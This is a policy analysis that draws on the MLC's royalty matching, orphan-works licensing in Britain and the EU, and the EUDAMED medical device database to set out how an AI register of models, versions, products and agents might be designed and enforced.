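Once the MLC had its funding, its main job was to work out which song each stream belonged to. Streaming services report recordings, but the mechanical royalty goes to whoever owns the song, and dozens of singers may have recorded it. The industry identifies a recording by an ISRC, a song by an ISWC, and a writer or publisher by an IPI number. If a record company leaves out a code or mistypes it, the MLC has to compare titles and names, which people spell in different ways. An AI register would have to connect developers, models and products in much the same way, after deciding which of them should have an entry.

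### From a stream to a payment

Suppose a service streams a live recording of a song by two writers in March. It reports the recording to the MLC and sends the month's royalties. The MLC and its contractor HFA look for the song in the MLC's database. The MLC (2025) told the Copyright Office that outside firms also run their own searches, check existing matches, look for the same recording on other services, and identify non-musical content so that it doesn't draw royalties. The MLC makes the first payment in June.

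Once the MLC has found the song, it checks who has claimed it. If the first writer's publisher has claimed half and nobody has claimed the rest, the MLC pays half and holds the remainder. If two publishers have claimed 60 and 50 percent, the total exceeds 100 percent, so they have to upload evidence and agree on a split. Some users complain that the MLC's online tool for this covers only claims made in the past 90 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* (2026).

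Songs also change owners. When one publisher buys another's catalogue, both sides can now approve the transfer online, which required a manual form until 2025. US writers can also end old publishing contracts after several decades, but the law was unclear about who should then collect the streaming royalties. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination Rights, Royalty Distributions, Ownership Transfers, Disputes, and the Music Modernization Act* (2024), the MLC held back the affected money from October 2022's streams onward while the Office wrote a rule. The final rule gave the royalties to whoever owned the song after the contract ended. Cleaner data would not have settled these cases, because they needed a legal decision.

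The MLC tries again every month to match its unmatched recordings, as new registrations come in. It also publishes a list of the 3,000 with the most unpaid royalties, so that owners can look for their own songs. In 2025 it tracked down more than 220 owners who had never registered and paid them nearly $4 million.

The MLC's *Annual Report 2025* shows how much repeated attempts raise the match rate, which is the share of royalty dollars the MLC has linked to a registered song, even if no owner has claimed it. For 2021 streams, the rate rose from 83.1 percent after the first attempt to 93.9 percent by March 2026. For 2025 streams, it had so far risen from 84.5 percent to 88.6 percent. The first attempt has never matched more than 85.3 percent for any year, although the database has grown to more than 50 million songs. One likely reason is that people keep releasing music before anyone registers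 the songs.

Matching a song doesn't always lead to full payment. By November 2025 the MLC had matched 91.9 percent of all royalties since 2021 but distributed only 84.8 percent, mostly because some owners had not claimed their shares. As of March 2026, it still held $477 million from streams in 2021 to 2024. About $253 million was for recordings it could not match, $204 million was for unclaimed shares of matched songs, and $20 million was on hold for other reasons.

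The MLC must eventually divide the unmatched and unclaimed money among the owners it has identified, in proportion to their market share, and it plans to start in 2027. If it had paid out all $457 million in March 2026, a publisher with a quarter of the market would have received about $114 million, some of it earned by other people's songs. Publishers must pass at least half of this money to their songwriters, but they still gain when an owner stays missing, and they hold most of the votes on the MLC's board. So far they don't seem to have slowed the search, since later attempts have cut the unpaid money for those four years by $260 million. The Copyright Office has recommended that an independent accountant verify the market-share calculations, according to the Society of Composers & Lyricists' *Music Creator Organizations Applaud Copyright Office “Best Practices” Recommendations*.

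### What an 8 percent failure rate means

In its June 2026 decision to keep the MLC in place, the Copyright Office noted that the database covered more than 53 million works and that the match rate was about 92 percent. The match rate measures royalty money, so the unmatched 8 percent is not a share of the works in the database. Those works are all registered already, and the unmatched money comes from recordings that the MLC can't connect to any of them.

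According to The MLC's *June 2026 Member Updates* (2026), that month's royalties were about $91.5 million. If 8 percent of that stays unmatched, owners miss out on $7.3 million a month, or $88 million a year. The unmatched amount is larger when the first payments go out, at $14.2 million if the first matching attempt fails for 15.5 percent of the money, as it did in 2025.

The work needed to close the gap depends on the number of recordings. By the end of 2025 the MLC had given music distributors data on more than 6.6 million unmatched recordings. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 550,000 hours, or about 300 people working for a year. The MLC has a little over 180 staff for all its work. At $40 an hour, each check would cost $3.33, which is more than it would recover for a recording that has earned $3. Checking the monthly list of the 3,000 most valuable recordings would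 take only 250 hours.

In *Summary of ex parte meeting regarding Redesignation of the Mechanical Licensing Collective*, Castle (2025), a lawyer for the Artist Rights Institute, objects to sorting recordings by value. He argues that recordings owed less than $3 deserve the same attention as those owed hundreds, because Congress wanted an accurate database. That is a fair point about the database, but staff time is limited, and automated matching is better suited to recordings owed small amounts.

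His complaint about wrong matches is more serious. He told the Copyright Office that some recording codes link to between 18 and 100 different song codes in the MLC's database, even when the recording isn't a medley. He also said owners had no way to undo a wrong match. He says services had earlier treated the owner of Sting's "Fragile (Live)" as unknown, although the song was plainly "Fragile" and "Live" described only the recording.

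The match rate doesn't reflect these mistakes, because a wrong match counts as a success. Suppose the MLC matches 92 percent of $91.5 million in a month but links 2 percent of the matched money to the wrong songs. About $1.7 million then goes to the wrong owners that month, but the rate is still 92 percent, and looser matching would raise it.

Castle wants the Copyright Office to hold the MLC to a benchmark such as the 93 percent match rate that CMRRA, a Canadian licensing agency, reports. The MLC's rates for 2021 to 2023 are already above that figure or within a tenth of a point of it, so the target would achieve little and could encourage careless matching. A better test would be for an outside checker to listen to a random sample of 1,000 matches. If 20 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 3 percent. The Copyright Office has already recommended fuller disclosure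 of match rates, and an error rate would be the most useful figure to add.

### One database or several linked ones

The MLC keeps one database because it has to pay one amount to each owner. According to the MLC's *Initial Submission* (2024), the public can search the same data that the MLC uses to match and pay, so an owner who spots a mistake can gain money by reporting it. A single database also gives everyone one place to send corrections. But the MLC exports its data to services and publishers around the world, and Castle complains that the errors go with it.

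On 28 May 2026 the EUIPO, the EU's trademark office, published a study of the databases that hold information about copyright works in the EU. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* (2026), the office found duplicate and inconsistent records across many public and private databases. Standard codes exist for books, recordings, songs and people, but some industries and countries use them far less than others. The EUIPO's proposed service, CopyrightView, would link the existing databases and leave their owners in control of the records. The next steps are an expert group and feasibility studies.

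The organisations that the EUIPO consulted broadly supported the idea, provided that it didn't duplicate their own systems. It should therefore be easier to agree on than the Global Repertoire Database, which collecting societies would have had to fund alongside their own databases. Linking doesn't remove distrust, though, as WIPO found with its International Music Registry.

Linked databases can also hold conflicting records. If a French database lists one publisher for a song and a Swedish database lists another, a linking service can display both, but a broadcaster still doesn't know whom to pay. The service also depends on its members staying online. If a search needs ten databases and each works 99 percent of the time, at least one will be down for almost a tenth of searches. Keeping copies would help, but a service that copied every record would itself be a central database.

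The EU is considering a central register for a narrower purpose, recording which owners have opted out of AI training. According to Wolters Kluwer's blog, the European Commission is exploring a register that software can read, and the European Parliament asked in March 2026 for the EUIPO to manage opt-outs. A central list makes sense here because a developer could check millions of works against it at once but could hardly ask every owner.

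The designers would still have to choose what one opt-out covers. A photographer with 20,000 pictures could file a single opt-out under her name, but a developer could apply it only to pictures that carried her name. An opt-out for her website would miss copies elsewhere. One entry per picture, with a code computed from the image, would catch exact copies but require 20,000 filings. The date of each opt-out also matters, because a developer may have copied a picture lawfully before the owner objected. Spain proposed in 2024 that developers stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out, but didn't explain how that would apply to a model already on the market. It withdrew the proposal two months later.

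An AI body could combine the two designs. It needs one official list of names, because a suspension has to apply to the same model everywhere. Test results, computing records and incident files could stay with developers, cloud companies and agencies, as long as everyone uses the names on the list. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes what can happen without a shared list. Germany has had at least five state and federal platforms with information about AI systems, and the same application sometimes appears on several of them under different names or with conflicting descriptions.

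### What an AI register would list

Suppose five developers each train two frontier models a year and release six versions of each. For each model, 1,000 customers fine-tune a copy by training it further on their own data, and other companies build 5,000 products on it. Each product runs 200 agents. In this example, the register would have 10 entries a year if it listed models and 10 million if it listed agents, though the real numbers will differ.

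| One entry for each | Entries a year | Who must report a change | What they would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | Developer | A new model, or its withdrawal |
| Version | 60 | Developer | Each update, or each substantial one |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10,000 | The customer that trained it | Further training, or a new use |
| Product | 50,000 | The company that sells it | A switch to another model, or a new purpose |
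| Agent | 10 million | The firm that runs it | Each start, copy, shutdown or change of owner |

A register with one entry per model would be short enough for officials to read closely, but it would miss an update that gave a model a dangerous new ability. Listing every version would record such updates, though it would need a rule about which updates count as new versions. Without one, a developer could call a new model an update to avoid fresh checks, or file so many trivial changes that nobody noticed the important one.

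Fine-tuned copies are harder to track. When a customer trains a copy on the developer's servers, the developer can report it. When a customer downloads a model and changes it on their own hardware, only the customer knows, and someone who has removed the model's safeguards has good reason not to report it. Requiring downloaders to report their copies would therefore bring in mainly the harmless ones. The regulator would do better to require the original developer to test, before release, how easily others can remove the safeguards.

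Products matter because the public knows their names. A customer who complains about a bank's chatbot may not know which model runs it. Peljto and colleagues cite Murad's argument that public registers should cover the whole decision-making system, which suits a citizen who wants to know how an office reached a decision. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities has to look at the model, since thousands of products may use the same one.

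It is unclear how many register entries a group of AI agents would need. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as Hadfield does, tying each agent to a responsible person or organisation. It defines an agent to include a copy that an agent makes of itself and a group of agents acting together, so a team of ten could count as eleven. If each of the ten made 20 copies of itself a day, the team would add 200 entries daily. Reading a filing for each would overwhelm any office. It would be simpler to give the responsible firm one entry and a block of numbers, and require it to keep its own log of which agent used which number.

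An 8 percent failure rate would leave 800,000 of the 10 million agents without a known owner. That would be worse than the same failure in music. Songwriters lose money by staying unregistered, but fraudsters gain by running agents that nobody can trace, so the missing agents would probably include many of the most harmful ones. Blycha and colleagues also warn about unregistered agents that can copy themselves, and a filing duty will not make such an agent report its copies.

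A register can keep these layers separate but linked, as music databases do with songs and recordings. The central list would hold models and versions, and each product's record would point to the model it uses. In the example, developers release 60 versions a year, each affecting 5,000 products. If every product's record repeated the model's details, product companies would have to make 300,000 corrections a year. With pointers, developers would make 60, and product companies would file only when they switched models or stayed on an older version. If they didn't report staying on an older version, an investigator could blame the wrong version.

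### Keeping the history

Peljto and colleagues also examined how a register should handle change. They turned a 2025 proposal by Lorenz for a German national AI register into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms. The proposal calls for "bitemporal" records, which give both the date each fact became true and the date the register recorded it.

Suppose a developer puts version 5 of a model into use on 1 March but reports it only on 20 March. In April it discovers that some customers had received it on 25 February. Officials would add a line to the record each time and never delete one.

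| Recorded on | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Version 4 in use from 1 January |
| 20 March | Version 5 in use from 1 March |
| 5 April | Correction: version 5 in use from 25 February |

If the model causes an accident on 10 March, an investigator can see that version 5 was running and that the regulator still believed it was version 4. Replacing "version 4" with "version 5" in the record would have erased the evidence of the late report. Keeping both the date of a change and the date it was reported also helps when a publisher sells a song in June and reports the sale in August, since the MLC has to know who owned it in July.

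The two German platforms fell short of this, as far as outsiders could tell. Peljto and colleagues could not establish whether entries had to change after a substantial update to a system, or how often anyone checked them. One of the platforms, MaKI, covers the federal administration and relies on voluntary entries. Its field for data protection assessments was blank, without explanation, for every system they examined. A blank could mean that nobody did the assessment, that the system didn't need one, or that the result was secret. They cite a survey of European registers that recommends requiring officials to explain missing information.

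Registers also differ on when an entry should begin and end. Lorenz would list only systems that are or have been in use, because planned projects had crowded MaKI. In May 2026 MaKI described 115 active systems and 205 in planning or decommissioning. Several European cities developed a shared standard that instead labels each system with one of seven stages, from planned to retired. The labels would suit an AI body better, because it needs to hear about a frontier model before release and needs the records of retired models in case victims sue years later. Users who don't want to see planned systems can hide them with a search filter.

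Peljto and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist gives a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of a system's effect on fundamental rights. They also examined only public information, so the platforms may keep better histories internally. Histories can't help with systems that were never registered, and Peljto and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had put nothing in the national register. The same research found that even entries with little detail had some benefit, because filling in the form made officials consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was.

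An AI register should also accept records it can't yet match. The Music Modernization Act requires the public music database to list unmatched works as well as matched ones, with different information for each, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Public Musical Works Database and Transparency of the Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2020). An incident report about "the assistant on my bank's website" could stay on a similar list until the bank's product record identified the model. Staff could check the unmatched reports against the register every month, as the MLC does with recordings. If a report or a cloud company's records named a version missing from the register, staff could ask the developer why.

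## Keeping the work of applying in proportion to its benefit

People file with a register only when it seems worth the trouble, so a register can be nearly empty even if every entry has a clear name and a full history. On 29 October 2014, two ways to use orphan works (works whose owners can't be found) took effect in Britain. One was a national licensing scheme open to anyone, and the other was an EU-wide exception for libraries, archives and museums. Both required a diligent search for the owner first, and few people used either.

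### Britain's forecast and its results

The UK government announced in *UK opens access to 91 million orphan works* (2014) that its licensing scheme could widen access to at least 91 million works, including diaries, photographs and documentary films. Applicants had to search for the owner and send a record of the search to the Intellectual Property Office, which checked it and charged a fee. Licences lasted up to seven years and covered only the United Kingdom. The office kept the fee for eight years in case the owner appeared.

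Officials expected to license far fewer than 91 million works. In the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan Works* (2014), an impact assessment from earlier that year, they forecast 1,500 to 3,000 a year. At the higher rate, licensing 91 million would take about 30,000 years. The 91 million was a rough figure. For each type of collection, officials used the midpoint of a range of estimates of the orphan share. For newspapers the range was 4 to 95 percent, so they counted half of the British Library's 112.5 million issues as orphans, which accounted for 56 million of the total.

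According to the Intellectual Property Office's 2020 review, the scheme licensed 828 works between October 2014 and April 2019, for £21,571.77 in fees. *Orphan Works, Mass-Digitisation of Cultural Heritage, and Licensing Barriers* (Korn, Kheria and Terras, 2026) gives totals of 1,832 works and £53,744.36 after about ten years. Its count comes from the public register, which also lists withdrawn applications, so the number of licensed works is probably lower.

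| Time since launch | Works | Lowest forecast | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 247 licensed | 1,500 | 16% |
| 4½ years | 828 licensed | 6,700 | 12% |
| About 10 years | 1,832 on the register | 15,000 | 12% |

Applications to the orphan works scheme did not increase as people became familiar with it. The scheme received 48 in its first year and 40 in the year to August 2020, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works licensing scheme* (2020).

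Officials had based the forecast on Canada, which licensed about 750 works a year under a similar scheme. They doubled that figure for the low estimate and quadrupled it for the high one, mainly because the Canadian scheme excludes unpublished works. Britain received applications faster than Canada, with 222 by August 2020, or 38 a year, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020). Canada dealt with 421 between 1991 and 2009, or 22 a year. But the average British application covered fewer than five works, compared with 30 in Canada, because most institutions with thousands of works did not apply and many applicants wanted only a single poem or photograph.

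### What one application cost

The fees for the 828 works average £26 each. The British Film Institute told the 2020 review that a diligent search cost the British Library well over £28.60 an hour, so the average fee would not have paid for an hour of searching.

That average combines two very different groups. According to *Orphan works*, the Intellectual Property Office's review of the first twelve months, commercial users paid £7,980.77 for 35 works, or £228 each, and non-commercial users paid £21.20 for 212 works, or 10 pence each. By 2019, 84 percent of the copyright licences were non-commercial, so the typical user paid almost nothing for the copyright licence itself.

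Suppose a museum wants to put one old photograph on its website. The 2014 assessment allowed 3.5 hours to search for the photograph's owner, which costs £100 at £28.60 an hour. The application fee adds £20 and the copyright licence 10 pence, for a total of about £120 before tax. One application can cover up to 30 photographs. For 30, the application fee is only £80, but the searches cost £3,003, or 97 percent of the total, so waiving every fee would save the museum little.

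The scrapbooks of the Scottish poet Edwin Morgan contain about 54,000 items. Korn and colleagues cite an estimate that one person would need nearly 15 years to search for all the copyright owners. Even at about half an hour per item, the search would cost more than £750,000 at the British Library's rate. If every item proved to be an orphan work, the application fees would add £144,000, and the licences would expire after seven years.

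Commercial users were more likely to find the fee itself too high. The minimum order for printing an image on clothing was originally 5,000 items. One user asked for smaller quantities, perhaps as few as 10, and the office eventually lowered the minimum to 500.

The Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan Works* (2012), an earlier impact assessment, quotes a warning that checking each case would put people off and that such a scheme was "likely to be very little used". Officials planned instead to accredit institutions and check a sample of their searches. They expected archives to clear 5 to 10 percent of their collections in ten years, for a net benefit of £417 million. By 2014 they had switched to checking every application and cut the expected net benefit to roughly zero. They reasoned that mass digitisation would now take place under the EU exception.

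### Taking the risk instead

The 2014 assessment assumed that most users would stop taking legal risks once they had a lawful alternative. *Where are all the orphans* (Ash, 2018) surveyed 27 British libraries, museums, archives and other heritage institutions. Twenty had not used the licensing scheme, six had, and one had not heard of it. Eleven said they had made orphan works available under a policy of managing the risk and taking material down if someone complained. One respondent called this "a more cost-effective use of public funds".

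The sample is small, but the risk seems to have been low. Twelve institutions told Ash how many takedown requests they had received for a recent project. Ten had received none, and two had received one each.

A rough calculation suggests why a museum might risk using a photograph without a licence. National museum directors estimated that owners turn up after a diligent search in about 1 percent of cases. If 1 in 100 unlicensed photographs led to a claim, a museum would save money by skipping the £120 application unless the average claim cost more than £12,000. Claims would probably be more common without a search. At 5 in 100, the threshold would fall to £2,400, which is still a lot for an old photograph that the museum can remove from its website the same day.

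### The EU's database

The EU exception had no fees. A library searched for the owner, kept a record of the search, and entered the work in the EUIPO's database, after which every member state had to treat it as an orphan. Even so, the European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) gives totals of only 7,597 works and 122 active users in October 2022.

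Institutions mostly blamed the required search. Each country could add to the EU's list of sources that a searcher must consult, and the national lists ranged from 25 sources in Finland to 229 in Germany. At five minutes a source, Finland's list would take about two hours and Germany's about nineteen, though a search for one book needs only the sources that cover books. Some countries require searchers to consult every relevant source, while others, such as Belgium, accept less. Institutions also complained that some sources were irrelevant or impossible to consult.

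The length of the lists can't be the whole explanation, because German institutions seem to have had more success with the exception than most. The Commission's staff thought clear rules on compensating owners who came forward might have helped there. Elsewhere, a library could finish a search and still not know what it would owe if the owner appeared. *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it!*, a Wolters Kluwer post by members of a network of heritage professionals, also criticizes the database for handling large collections poorly.

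The database had been much bigger in June 2020, when it held 18,649 works, 61 percent of them from British institutions. The EUIPO removed the British entries after the Brexit transition ended that December. About 7,300 works had come from other countries, so those countries added a net total of only about 300 by October 2022.

Nearly all of the British entries probably came from *Spare Rib*, a feminist magazine with 4,558 contributors that ran from 1972 to 1993. The British Library had used the exception to put all 239 issues online. Korn and colleagues report about 11,400 orphan works in the magazine, and the 2020 review gives a total of 11,368 for all British institutions. More than half of the EU's database therefore seems to have come from this one project. The library took the magazine offline when Britain lost the exception.

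The Commission proposed no changes to the directive, partly because the EU had adopted a different approach in 2019. It also cited institutions' rare use of the directive and limited interest in reform. This second reason is weak because the institutions blamed the directive's own requirements for the low use.

### Asking whether a work is still on sale

Under the 2019 rules, a library no longer has to find out who owns a work. It makes a reasonable effort to check that the work is out of commerce, meaning nobody sells it through the usual channels. If a representative CMO exists for that type of work, the library needs a copyright licence from it, and the licence also covers owners who never joined the CMO. If there is no such CMO, an exception lets the library publish the work on a non-commercial website. In both cases the library must first list the work on an EUIPO portal and wait six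 months. Owners can opt out at any time.

The portal has 2.7 million entries, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Out-of-commerce regime does not solve access to 20th century heritage*. That is about 355 times as many as the orphan works database had in 2022. Only 394 owners have opted out, roughly one for every 6,900 entries. Public bodies in the three countries that use the portal most pay about €1.2 million a year for copyright licences, less than €1 for each work they have listed.

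The comparison somewhat overstates the portal's advantage, because the portal also accepts photographs that do not appear in a book or magazine, and works whose owners are known. But nearly every orphan work is also out of commerce, so libraries could often choose either route, and the one that required no diligent search attracted far more entries.

Even so, the rules are a failure according to the post, which draws on the experience of heritage institutions. Slovakia, the Netherlands and Czechia account for 92 percent of the entries, and 11 member states have none. Works from 1950 to 1999 make up only about 10 percent of the material on Europeana, the EU's online heritage collection.

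They blame negotiations with CMOs for much of this. When a representative CMO exists, a library cannot use the exception, even if the two never agree on terms. A CMO gains little by licensing old pamphlets and loses nothing by stalling, and some talks have taken four years. A film or illustrated book may need agreements with several CMOs. They propose requiring CMOs to publish suitable terms in advance, and letting libraries use the exception wherever a CMO does not.

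### What the search protects

Artists and photographers see the diligent search as a basic protection and complain mainly that many searches were too weak. The Design and Artists Copyright Society, which represents more than 100,000 visual artists, told the 2020 review that nobody had contacted it during a search. The British picture libraries' association had received 58 search requests, although the office had licensed 652 still images. Photographers also fear that dishonest sellers will strip the name from a digital picture and pass it off as an orphan work. One of Ash's respondents paid for a copyright licence for an image from the Imperial War Museum and heard two days later from a nephew in Australia.

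In Canada, 22 percent of applications went no further because a search had found the owner. The Commission's staff also point out that a library has to search only once and then has legal certainty. Owners rarely reappear after a search, but that could mean either that searches work or that owners never hear about the use.

The argument is stronger when the owner has less to lose. For a non-commercial use, a museum spends about £100 on searching so that a missing owner can collect 10 pence. Many owners care more about being credited or being able to refuse, but the right to have a work taken down addresses much of that concern. A commercial publisher, however, earns money from the work, and the average fee of £228 in the first year is worth protecting.

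As Korn and colleagues describe Israel's law, the effort required to find a work's owner depends on the work's age and subject. Libraries that use works non-commercially have limited liability, while commercial users must advertise their plans first and pay if the owner appears.

### A test for an AI register

Users of orphan works paid for searches that mainly protected copyright owners. An AI developer that files a report on its model would be in a similar position, because most of the benefit goes to the public. Legislators can estimate in advance whether developers will file anyway.

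Let C be the cost of filing, B the filer's gain from being on the register, F the fine for staying off it, and p the chance that officials detect and fine a firm that doesn't file. A firm that considers only money will file if C is less than B + p × F. The figures below are invented, except the $90 million, which is 90 days at the maximum daily fine in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Filer | C | B | p × F | Files? |
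|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, long report | $300,000 | $0 | 5% of $90 million = $4.5 million | Yes |
| Small software company, 40-hour form | $4,000 | $0 | 2% of $50,000 = $1,000 | No |
| Same company, if its customers check the register | $4,000 | $20,000 in extra sales | $1,000 | Yes |
| Same company, half-hour form | $50 | $0 | $1,000 | Yes |

Long filings can work for a few large developers if officials collect fines. If there is no chance of a fine, even a frontier developer has no financial reason to file. Small companies need a short form or a reason to want to be listed.

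A duty can pass this test and still waste effort. If 10,000 small companies each spent 40 hours on a form, they would use 400,000 hours, the work of more than 200 people for a year. An office with ten reviewers could spend less than two hours reading each form. It would do better to ask everyone for a one-page notice and only frontier developers for a detailed file. It could then examine a random sample of the small companies closely. British officials planned a similar system in 2012.

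The office would also need a way to detect firms that don't register, since it can't tell this from the number of entries alone. Cloud companies' records could expose a missing frontier developer. For AI products, officials could check a random sample of 200 that government has bought against the register. If 70 were missing, the register would lack about 35 percent of the AI products that government buys, give or take seven points. Officials would need a separate count of firms that stayed off by claiming an exemption.

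Officials should also look at who is filing. One library's magazine made the EU's orphan works database look more than twice as useful as it was to everyone else. Similarly, if a large AI company registered thousands of minor products, the total could hide the absence of hundreds of smaller firms.

The British office recorded where people left its online form, which is easy to do. In the first year, 439 left at the page that asked for the work's title, 136 at the price and only 17 at the payment page. Officials did not know why so many left so early. An AI office could ask firms for contact details at the start, then ask some of those that gave up why they did.

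Completed forms can show which questions to drop. By August 2020 the British office had refused none of its 222 applications, though applicants had withdrawn 49, some after finding the owner. If an AI office read several hundred filings and never acted on the answers to a question, it could delete that question.

Someone must also be required to act on the warning signs. The Intellectual Property Office acknowledged in *Orphan Works* (2017) that applications had not reached the forecast of 1,500 works a year. Three years later, the office's review concluded that the scheme was working broadly as intended and recommended keeping it, noting that low use had at least kept running costs down. A law creating an AI register could state how many filings legislators expect in the first year. If fewer than half arrived, the registration office would have to shorten the form, enforce the duty to file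 or explain publicly why the forecast was wrong.

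## Building the database in stages and on time

Officials can count missing filings only once a register is open. The European Union's database of medical devices, EUDAMED, was due in March 2020, but companies across the EU did not have to use any part of it until 28 May 2026. It is the closest official precedent for an AI register, because a public authority is building it to track products that can hurt people, and the makers must file.

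### Six modules

By late 2011 Europe's rules on medical devices were under heavy criticism. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years made breast implants with industrial silicone, harming thousands of women. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) describes the records of that period as thin and scattered. Neither doctors nor the public could see the earlier EU databank, so several countries had built their own registers, some of them incompatible with one another.

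In 2017 the EU passed one law on medical devices and another on diagnostic tests. Both required the Commission to build a single database, which its developers divided into six modules.

| Module | What it records | Opened for voluntary use | Compulsory from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Manufacturers, their EU representatives and importers | December 2020 | 28 May 2026 |
| Devices | Each product and its unique identifier | October 2021 | 28 May 2026 |
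| Certificates | Approvals by notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before sale | October 2021 | 28 May 2026 |
| Market surveillance | Checks and measures by national authorities | No voluntary period | 28 May 2026 |
| Vigilance | Serious incidents, corrective actions and safety reports | No voluntary period | Not among the first four |
| Clinical studies | Applications to test devices on patients, and their assessment | No voluntary period | Not among the first four |

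### How the date moved

The 2017 device law required the Commission to publish a notice by 25 March 2020, after an independent audit, confirming that the whole database worked. Advisera's *Article 34* reproduces the original wording. The law's main rules were to apply two months after that deadline. If unforeseeable circumstances delayed the database, the duty to use it would begin six months after the notice.

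The Commission first postponed the database in October 2019. *Eudamed to Launch in 2022 for Both Devices and IVDs* (Brennan, 2019) reported that the Commission had concluded it could not open the database until every module worked and had passed the audit. It planned to launch everything together in May 2022, when the law on diagnostic tests would take effect. The device law's start date did not move, so its rules were due to apply for two years without the database.

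In April 2020 the EU delayed its Medical Device Regulation by a year because of the pandemic. The amendment also moved the deadline for the notice that the Eudamed database was fully functional to 25 March 2021, although the Commission had already announced a launch in May 2022. IQVIA's *Proposal to delay EU MDR implementation brings good news* (2020) called the new date "curious". A month later the Commission promised to open each module for voluntary use as soon as it was ready, according to Mezher's *EC sets timeline for rolling out Eudamed modules* (2020).

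The May 2022 launch did not happen either. Medtech Insight's *EU Medtech Sector 'Stunned' And 'Speechless' At Proposals For Further Delays* reported a likely delay of two more years, which people in the industry blamed on a shortage of resources and the unfinished clinical studies module.

By January 2024 the Commission expected to finish that module no earlier than the third quarter of 2026. The law did not require anyone to use any module until all six were ready, so nobody would have had to use the database before late 2027, and some transitional periods would have run until 2029. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Commission asked legislators to let each module become compulsory separately.

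The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860*, adopted in June 2024, attributes the delay to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, to the technical complexity of the clinical studies module's requirements and workflows. The duty to use a module starts six months after the Commission declares that the module works. The matching national registration rules end at the same time, so companies don't have to register twice.

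Auditors reported on four modules in June 2025, and the Commission published its declaration on 27 November. Since 28 May 2026, companies have had to enter new devices in Eudamed before selling them. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025), companies had until late November 2026 to enter devices already on the market, and notified bodies have until May 2027 to enter older certificates.

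Releasing the modules separately made the device register compulsory at least sixteen months earlier than the old rule would have allowed, but still about half a year later than the Commission had hoped, which was late 2025. The module for incident reports was still not ready. In December 2025 BSI, one of the notified bodies, said the Commission expected to declare it ready in the third quarter of 2026, which would make it compulsory in early 2027 at the earliest.

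### What companies and regulators did meanwhile

After the 2019 postponement of Eudamed, the heads of the national device regulators called the alternatives "heavily burdensome administrative transitional solutions" in an open letter. *Eudamed's 2-Year Delay* (Brennan, 2019) quotes their warning that these would be costly and hard to apply consistently.

In the meantime, countries relied on national systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes years of legal uncertainty and parallel reporting channels. Germany required its manufacturers and importers to use the Actors module from May 2021, five years before the EU made it mandatory. Incident reports and applications for clinical studies kept going to the national authorities.

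Suppose a manufacturer has 300 products and spends half an hour on each entry. Entering them all in one register takes 150 hours, while five national registers take 750. A larger loss, though harder to measure, was that regulators had no complete European list to consult when a product turned out to be dangerous.

Many companies registered before the duty took effect. By late 2025 the three open modules had more than 85,000 users, roughly 700 times as many as were active on the EU's orphan works database in 2022. Device makers knew that registration would become compulsory, and for German ones it already was. An AI office could likewise use a voluntary period as practice for a duty that legislators have already passed.

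### What it cost

The most detailed public cost figures cover only 2023. They come from *The EUDAMED Files*, a scathing blog post by OpenRegulatory, a company that sells regulatory software and built a rival search tool. According to internal documents the company obtained through a request to the Commission, spending that year was €9.2 million, 58 percent over the planned €5.8 million, and the project's timesheet listed 57 people.

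If the project cost €5.8–9.2 million a year from 2018 to 2025, the total would be €46–74 million, though this is only a guess because annual spending probably varied a good deal. The total would still be small for the industry. European device sales are about €170 billion a year, so the 2023 spending equals roughly five cents per €1,000 of sales.

The company says it built its own tool in about 30 working days. But that tool searches data EUDAMED had already collected, and doesn't have to verify companies' identities, take in their filings, or handle confidential cases for national authorities. The company's complaints about the data deserve more attention, since it found duplicate companies and missing certificates among more than 500,000 devices. Gaps were likely while entry was voluntary, but opening a database early exposes faults like duplicates while officials still have time to fix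 them.

### The EU's database of high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the Commission to build a similar database for AI. High-risk systems under the Act are mainly those used in sensitive fields, such as hiring, education, credit or policing, and those that serve as safety components of products. The database covers the first group, while medical devices that contain AI belong in EUDAMED.

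Under Article 49, the provider, meaning the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, must register itself and the system before release. A public authority that wants to use a high-risk system must also register that use, but a private employer or bank need not. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, must register them at national level.

Under Article 71, the Commission and the member states set up and maintain the database, and the public can search most of it. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The database lists systems rather than the general-purpose models they are built on, so it would not serve as a register of frontier models.

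The AI Act requires a provider in a sensitive field to register even if it decides that its own system is exempt, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Providers would still have had to record their reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

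But an authority can only ask firms it knows about. Suppose 50 firms sell software that screens job applicants, and 30 consider their product exempt. Without the duty, the database would list 20 firms, and officials could not tell whether the other 30 had claimed an exemption or ignored the law.

Parliament and the Council restored the duty in a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026). Lewis Silkin, another law firm, reports that the final text, which the Council later approved, keeps the duty with a simplified form.

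The Omnibus also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

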